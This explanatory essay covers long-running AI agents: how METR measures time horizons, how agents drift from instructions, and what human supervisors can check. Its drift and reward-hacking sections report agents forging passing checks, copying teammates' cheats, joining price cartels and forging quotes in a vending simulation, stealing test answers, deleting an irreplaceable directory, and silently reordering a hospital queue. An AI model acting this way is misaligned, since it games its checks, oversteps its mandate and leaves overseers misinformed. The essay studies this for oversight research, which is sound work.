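# The ethics of long-running autonomous AI agents, and why public deliberation trails investment

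## What a long-horizon agent is and how its reach is measured

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps over hours, days or longer, choosing the steps itself. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent told to "find out why the payroll system is slow and fix it" searches files, writes and runs programs, and uses the results to decide what to do next, often with nobody watching. AI companies already give such agents much of their own programming and research, and investors are spending heavily in the expectation that other businesses will do the same.

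Handing work over in this way raises old questions about delegation. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the agent's mandate is what the principal has authorised, including any limits. Can the principal tell whether the agent is keeping to its mandate, and stop it in time if not? Who answers for the damage when the work goes wrong? What about people who are affected but never agreed to any of it? A chatbot raises these questions too, but a human normally has to act on its answer before it has any consequences. The questions are also political, because companies are putting agents to work faster than legislatures and citizens are deciding what rules they want. How pressing these questions are depends partly on how much work an agent can do unaided.

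### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model only continues the text it is given. Ordinary software turns it into an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on long tasks, calls this software the harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file system and a way to run code. The model writes a plan and requests an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds or thousands of times, until the model reports that the job is complete or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

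A model can attend to only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness summarises older steps or saves notes that the model can look up later. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers conflate three properties. A task is long-horizon if it needs many steps; a model has long context if it can attend to a lot of text at once; a system has long-term memory if information survives from one step or session to another. An agent with a short context can still finish a long task if its harness keeps good summaries. The survey also reports that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish, so any figure given for a model applies to that model in a particular harness.

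In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a charity keeps ten years of donor records in an old system that exports them only in nightly batches. On Monday the director asks an agent to move the records into a new database, merge the duplicates and write a report on donations by Friday. The agent must not delete the original files or contact donors. It opens the first batch, finds that the column names changed in 2019 and writes a program to reconcile them. The program fails on some dates, so the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and runs it again. On Tuesday it reaches the duplicates and has to decide whether "J. Okafor" and "James Okafor", at the same address, are one donor or a father and son. It picks a rule and applies it to four thousand records. On Thursday the new totals come out £312 below the old ones. The agent traces the gap to refunds entered as negative gifts, and on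 Friday the director reads its two-page report.

A chatbot could have advised on every one of these steps. But then the director would have read the advice about duplicates before anybody merged anything. With the agent, the rule for the Okafors took effect on Tuesday, all the later work rested on it, and the director may never learn that there was a choice to make. (An instruction from Monday may also have dropped out of the agent's summaries by Thursday.)

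### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks lack usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. METR then runs the agent about six times on each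 task and records whether it passes.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where the data determine α and β for each agent. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂ t equals α/β. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter length. How much shorter depends on β, the steepness with which success falls as tasks lengthen.

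A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

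The figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents typically work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same season, was about five hours. The thirty hours are the agent's running time, while the five hours are how long a human expert would need for a task that the agent has even odds of completing. Quantity doesn't count either, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

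### Doubling times and the judgement gap

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of that change came from the new mix of tasks rather than the models.

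By spring the best agents were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper bound. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. METR labels any estimate above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

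METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older seven-month doubling.

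Results were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, and a computer can check a program or a sum far more easily than a choice of research direction. Two kinds of task are too few to show how wide the gap is across other work, but delegated jobs involve many decisions that no automatic test can settle, such as whether to merge the two Okafors.

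### From even odds to reliability

Few principals would be happy with an agent that fails half the time. How short must a task be before success is likely?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive hour of a task, with hours measured by how long a human would take. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon T as its half-life, so an agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). If T is 40 hours, about a working week, each hour of the task carries a 1.7% risk of failure, and an 80-hour task succeeds one time in four. The longest task that an agent completes with probability s is T × log₂(1/s). For 80% success that is 40 × 0.322, or about 13 hours. For 90% it is about 6 hours, and for 99% about 35 minutes.

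The constant-failure-rate model has some support. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that this model's exponential decay and METR's logistic curve gave horizons of similar size. But METR's measured 80% horizons can fall well below what a constant failure rate predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies 93 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 27 minutes. The gap is smaller for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger AI model from 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours, which implies about five hours at 80%. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% figure off METR's chart as four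 hours.

One explanation is that agents fail early or not at all. Ord came to accept this in 2026, concluding that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 430 hours, and the failure rate is constant within each task. At 40 hours the agent completes 6% of the hard tasks and 94% of the easy ones, which averages to 50%. The 80% point is about 7 hours, instead of the 13 hours expected if all tasks shared one constant failure rate, even though the agent's failure rate never declines during a task.

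Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these apart. If failure were mostly luck, the outcomes would often differ between runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs gives some evidence against a declining failure rate for five leading models in METR's older data, though the result for the newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. If failure depends more on the task than on chance, telling an agent to try again will often not help.

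The 99% horizon is the least certain figure. Nobody has measured it, and METR does not publish an estimate because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a logistic curve with Mythos Preview's ratio of 80% to 50% horizons would put the 99% horizon at 24 minutes, while Opus 4.5's ratio would put it at about one minute. So an agent that can often do a week's work may be reliable enough for a bank or hospital only on very short tasks.

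### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Naam's main complaint is that benchmark tasks are far tidier than real ones. In November 2026, he used data released by OpenAI and Google to estimate the 80% horizon of agents working inside those companies. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. He also derived horizons from a general index of AI capability, using its past relation to METR's results, and these were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. The longer figures are projections, not METR measurements of the same agents. According to Naam, METR expected a gap of up to tenfold because the people it times are new to the project and slower than insiders would be. Even a tenfold gap would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

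Agents do better in the company data than the 80% figures suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The kind of work mattered more than its length. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

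METR concedes most of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than economically valuable work, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when the scoring is holistic rather than automatic. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, because success on OpenAI's own work has also been rising. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. So far, a horizon measured on code has been a decent guide to whether performance elsewhere is improving, though a poor guide to its level.

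In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published a statistical critique of METR's scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart. The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era models. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. METR's researchers had already tried fitting a more flexible curve to each model, but this did not improve on the simple version. Nguyen and Fithian improved the fit by using a single shape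 for all the models at once.

Their warning about longer tasks is more convincing. The roughly straight line that holds up to about 30 hours may not continue for tasks of a week or a month. A flatter line there would make rapid doublings look more impressive than they are, and a steeper one would hide real gains. The human times were already least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

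## How an agent's conduct can depart from its instructions during a long task

On Monday, the charity's director told the agent to move the records. Suppose that on Wednesday it opens a batch in which volunteers once typed notes about donors' illnesses into the comments field. The notes are part of the records, but the director didn't know they were there. Does her instruction cover copying them into a database that the whole office can search?

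A human contractor would probably call the client. Whether an agent should do the same depends on how far the client's original consent covers circumstances nobody foresaw.

### When earlier consent covers a later act

Courts have long dealt with this problem under agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American common law, an agent has authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. Authority ends once circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. On this view, what the director said on Monday is evidence of what the director wants on Wednesday, and the medical notes are a reason to doubt that evidence.

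No instruction lists every step a task requires. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes, who needs no separate permission to pick up a socket wrench but may not open a laboratory to invent new brakes. Lawyers call this unstated permission implied authority, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes it as covering whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a human agent may have a duty to ask the principal when the instructions are ambiguous. A narrow exception for emergencies, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls agency of necessity, does not depend on the principal's consent. The textbook case is a ship's master who sells a rotting cargo because he cannot reach its owner.

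These rules apply to people, not software, but they suggest a sensible moral standard. The original consent still covers an act if the agent has good reason to think the principal would agree if she knew what it now knows. That reason has to come from her own words and conduct, because otherwise "she would have agreed" could justify almost anything. If the reason is weak and the act is hard to undo, the agent should ask. But asking takes up the principal's time, and an agent that checked with the director about each of four thousand possible duplicates would save her no work.

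The legal standard also assumes that the principal can step in, and that the agent still has its instructions in mind and can tell when circumstances have made them out of date. On the first point, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the rule that the principal must keep the ability to assess, instruct and dismiss the agent throughout the relationship. Long-horizon agents often fail to meet the second assumption, and their conduct then gradually departs from their mandate during a task, which is known as drift. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions.

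### Early mistakes that carry forward

In the most innocent cases, an agent's departure from its instructions starts with an ordinary error. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people read 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics and mark the step where each first went wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never solved the task, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake.

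Part of that jump may only reflect task difficulty, since hard tasks produce clusters of wrong steps even if no step causes the next. Zhao found the same problem in the success curves. But Rahman and colleagues also had AI models classify each mistake as new or as a result of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The models agreed only moderately on these labels, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence that mistakes compound.

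Strings of wrong steps are short, averaging about two steps by the percentages above if each step depends only on the one before. The lasting damage comes from the false belief or faulty file they leave behind. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse such material as if it were correct, so the output can be consistent and still wrong. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the final step looked fine. If the Okafors are father and son, for example, merging them moves gifts from one name to the other without changing the sum, so Thursday's check of the totals would not expose the mistake.

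An error of this kind isn't disobedience, but an agent can still overstep its limits during a long run. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions. The tasks required none of them, three quarters were irreversible, and many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space. The director's ban on deleting the original files is meant for this situation, but it can only help if the agent still has the instruction.

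### Limits that drop out of memory

During a long task, an agent may stop following a rule it was given at the start. The harness's summaries of earlier work are meant to keep the work moving, and they can easily leave out a rule that nobody has mentioned for days.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their session history is summarized. Each simulated session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, for 1,323 episodes in the main experiment, and a program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in view. After a single summary, 30% of episodes ended in a violation, well over half the 47% rate when the agent had never received the rule.

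Models varied widely around the average. GLM-5.1 had no violations after a summary, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%. Swapping summaries between models showed that the difference came from the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each of these two rates comes from only 15 runs, but other checks support the finding. In 81 episodes that Chen had several models judge, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 40% of those that were missing from it.

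The effect of losing an instruction depends on what kind it is. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not exposing a customer's social security number. Training gives a model some resistance to violating general norms, whatever its notes contain. But a rule like "do not contact donors" exists only in the text of the job, so the limits a particular principal sets are most at risk.

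Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which affected the violation rate. With a budget of 300 words, the rate fell to 7%. But long jobs involve repeated summaries, and after four rounds the rate reached 78%. Violations returned to zero when the harness restored the rule word for word after each summary, which added only about 47 tokens (word fragments).

A rule can also stop affecting an agent's behavior while it remains in the record. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first, but when the user asks it to resume cleaning after a long series of unrelated requests, it starts deleting emails without asking.

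Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios and ran each in four versions, with a short or long history and with the rule either restated or left in the earlier conversation. They tested seven models on the resulting 412 matched cases, with five repetitions. They counted a failure only if, with a long history, the agent finished the job safely when the rule was restated and unsafely when it was not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of cases. The other models' failure rates ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%, with the highest from a small model that runs on local machines.

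GPT-5.5 completed the job unsafely in 12.4% of cases when the history was long and the user did not repeat the approval rule. The rate was 1% when the history was short and the rule was not repeated, and also 1% when the history was long but the user repeated the rule. These results count against the objection that the user was unclear and the rule might have applied only to the first clean-up. If the wording were to blame, the rate should also have been high after a short history without a reminder.

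Small risks of this sort add up. Shen and colleagues show that if every occasion for breaking a rule carries at least a chance ε of doing so, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one violation in n occasions is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent that has followed its instructions so far has at least a 1% chance of departing from them on each new occasion, the chance that it will do so at least once in a hundred occasions is at least 63%. This calculation assumes that the risk never falls below 1%. If the risk shrinks fast enough as the work goes on, the agent may never depart from its instructions, and nobody has measured how the risk changes over weeks of real work.

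### Scores in place of purposes

An agent can remember every instruction and still pursue the wrong thing. Developers and customers usually want something that is hard to measure, so they measure something close to it. An agent can then earn a good score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, which is called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can reward the agent for doing this.

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The original 2025 test mainly measured whether a model could keep the business going without losing track of what it was doing, and results varied widely between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and customers demanding refunds, and scores an agent only on its final bank balance. Newer models can handle the length, and the concern is now how they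 make the money.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest with two rival models, according to Vending Times. It also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

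Conduct has not improved steadily from one model to the next. In May, Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, and that it still joined some price cartels. Two weeks later, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. A customer who chose between models by their balances alone could easily pick the one that behaved worse.

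A shop owner who tells a manager to make as much money as possible has not authorised forged quotes, and any reasonable manager knows that. By that standard, Opus 5 departed from its mandate, though in a narrow sense it did what the test rewarded. The best defence of the model is that the shop was simulated, so no real customer lost a refund, and that it might act differently in a real shop.

The same thing happens in less playful settings. In some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues read, agents wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific work where no automatic test would expose them. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts the most serious case, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems to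 steal the answers to a test.

### Conduct copied from other agents

Agents increasingly work in teams or take over one another's unfinished jobs, so when one departs from its instructions, the others can build on that departure.

Early research on goal drift looked at single agents. In 2025, Arike and colleagues gave models a simulated investment fund to run with a fixed goal, then sent them news and messages that pushed against that goal. Several models drifted from it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from late 2025. These models were told to maximise profit while messages pressed for lower emissions, and they barely drifted over 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already drifted. Several continued to drift in the same direction. Others seemed to identify the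 right goal but failed to sell the holdings that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the study's settings.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with each design and its predictions fixed in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which the system marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

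Agents may copy a visible cheat because it shows them how to pass a test they would otherwise fail, or because they infer from the label marking it as accepted that the system will tolerate it. To separate the two explanations, Vaid kept the cheat and changed the label. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the approval explains some of the copying and the example explains much of the rest. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Catching a cheat therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read it.

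Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held that share to 12%. Timing made a large difference in the smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

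The spread of cheating was limited. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap nearly vanished, and in the networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so models evidently differ a lot, and an agent can keep to its instructions in this situation.

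### Drift, misreading and badly given mandates

Who is to blame for a departure depends on whether it came from drift, a misreading or a bad mandate. Suppose the charity's agent drifts, emailing donors on Thursday because a summary dropped the ban on contacting them. The director did her part, and the obvious people to question are those who built a memory system that discards rules it could easily keep. If the agent instead decides on Monday, with the ban in full view, that an automatic "your record has moved" notice doesn't count as contact, that misreading points towards the model and its developer. If the director had merely said "clear out the old system" and the agent had deleted the only copy of the files, she would have given a bad mandate, and much of the fault would be hers.

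Repeating the instruction helps to tell these cases apart. If the agent then complies, as GPT-5.5 usually did when Shen and colleagues tried this, it had lost track of the rule. If it still doesn't comply, either it misunderstands the rule or the rule is unclear. Menon and colleagues found a case of an unclear rule. GPT-5-mini appeared to drift until the researchers stated outright that the investment budget included shares the fund already owned. It then followed the goal consistently.

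Some cases fit more than one category. Vaid's agents were explicitly banned from cheating, but in most of the team experiments they were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, even though they saw no cheating. By comparison, 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they saw an empty record and were not given the sentence. A human employee given both messages by the same boss would have some excuse, but not a complete one, because the instructions also said what to do if the task was impossible.

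Departing from instructions can even be the better act. Menon and colleagues ran a second simulation in which agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. The instructions put insured patients first, the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agents to deviate, and the researchers counted any shift towards treating the sickest first as drift. Few people would want an agent to obey those instructions. But a nurse who objected could refuse openly, and the hospital would know it had to change the policy or find someone else. An agent that quietly reorders the queue may save lives, but it leaves the hospital with a false belief about what its system is doing and no reason to expect the next silent departure to be as humane.

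## What a human supervisor can check when an agent works for days

If someone at the hospital had been watching the queue, they would have noticed the agent's change. Oversight means a human's ability to understand, correct and stop an agent in time to matter. Its obvious purpose is to prevent harm, but it also keeps somebody answerable, so that a patient or donor can take a complaint to a person who had some say in what happened. People also want to make some decisions themselves, even if an agent would make them equally well. A charity's trustees, for example, may want to choose which lapsed donors to write to simply because it is their charity.

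These aims can come apart. Software that blocked every deletion would protect the charity's original files without anybody deciding anything. A director who clicked "approve" four thousand times without reading would put her name to every merged record and prevent nothing. (Whether it would be fair to blame her is a separate matter.)

### Tracking and tracing

Many diplomats and campaigners agreed that autonomous weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but they lacked a detailed account of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they hoped to extend to self-driving cars and other civilian systems.

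Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so its conduct would change if either did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were correct, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

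Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

On Monday, the charity's agent passes the tracking test. It leaves donors alone because the director told it to, and it would have written to them if she had asked. Suppose a summary omits the ban on Wednesday, but the agent has no reason to email a donor before Friday. The log shows no violation, even though the agent stopped tracking the director's wishes on Wednesday and a single puzzling record could have led it to email a donor. To judge whether the agent is under control, the director therefore needs some idea of what it would have done, in addition to the log. She could, for instance, check on Thursday that the ban is still in its notes. Even that isn't conclusive,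 since agents sometimes break a rule that is still on record.

Tracing is less demanding in one respect, because it doesn't require anybody to watch. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink, even if she couldn't control the car when it happened. Similarly, the director can be answerable for Tuesday's rule about duplicates, which she never saw, if she understood on Monday that the agent would settle such cases itself.

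Tracing fails when one person understands a system's limits and another accepts responsibility for its use, but nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the charity, the developer may know that summaries lose rules and expect customers to check, while the director knows she will answer to the donors but doesn't know that an agent can forget. Long tasks make this split more likely, because memory failures hardly matter in a five-minute job. On this account, operators have a duty to check that a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers, in this case the developer, have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

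Neither condition guarantees good conduct. An emergency-room agent that followed its hospital's policy of putting insured patients first could be under meaningful human control, and the fault would lie with the hospital.

### What a reviewer has time to see

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions overnight. At 30 seconds each, the director would need 8.3 hours, a full working day, to review them. In 30 seconds the director can read a command, but often can't work out what it will do.

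She could check a random 5% instead, which takes 25 minutes. If three of the 1,000 actions are harmful, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

For a 90% chance, she would have to read about 54% of the log, which would take four and a half hours. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 30 actions were harmful, she would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of them in the same 25 minutes. A random sample would probably reveal a habit of merging the wrong people's records, but it would probably miss the one deleted file.

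Approving every step lets a person stop harm before it happens. But it takes the full 8.3 hours, and the agent has to wait for each answer. It also misses problems that only show up across many steps, such as a rule for duplicates that looks sensible on each record but is wrong for a whole class of families. And users can't always tell from a request what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

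Asking the director only about irreversible steps takes far less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and some were probably tests. At that rate, the director would review eight of every 1,000 actions, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly told an American government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

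This arrangement misses reversible harm that nobody reverses. The merger of the two Okafors' records can be undone only while the old files exist and someone knows to look for a mistake. It becomes permanent when the charity wipes the old system. The arrangement also depends on a person or a program sorting the actions correctly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort agents' tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of rules banning each kind of action, this sorting let through 14% of the tools that should have been stopped and stopped 4% of those that should have been let through.

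Reviewing an agent's work only at the end avoids interruptions, but it is too late to stop an email that has already gone out. Mistakes often aren't visible in the finished work, and an early error can spoil everything after it, wasting time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents with checks only at the end and with checks at calculated intervals. They finished about 14% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them.

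A simplified calculation shows how often checking pays. Say a check takes c minutes and catches any mistake, each step has a small chance p of going wrong, and redoing a step takes r minutes. A mistake spoils half an interval's work on average, so checking every n steps costs roughly c/n + prn/2 minutes per step. That is lowest when

n = √(2c / pr)

If a check takes five minutes, redoing a step takes one minute and the error rate is 0.5% per step, a supervisor loses the least time by checking about every 45 steps, or 22 times in 1,000 steps. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, the best interval doubles. A more reliable agent therefore needs fewer checks, provided that its errors only waste time. Some errors also hurt people, such as a donor whose illness becomes office gossip, and this calculation leaves out that harm.

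### How people supervise agents in practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that as a machine does more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on. Yet they are still needed for the rare cases that the machine can't handle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Its evidence of lost skill comes largely from older automation, chatbots and developers' own accounts, so the loss of skill among people who supervise agents over months is more a plausible prediction than a finding.

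There is better evidence for approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because the approved requests may have deserved approval.

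Yan's experiment avoids this problem by fixing in advance which actions fell outside the mandate. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Nearly everyone allowed a harmless one, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, people still allowed 32%, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. They probably approved these actions because the actions looked helpful. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the whole session took about 11 minutes.

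Another group in the same experiment wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Still, 60% of the actions outside the assistant's mandate went through. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and then they usually said yes. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement.

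Confidence was also a poor guide for programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and planted defects in some of its work. Participants were told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. When a defect passed those checks, they still failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

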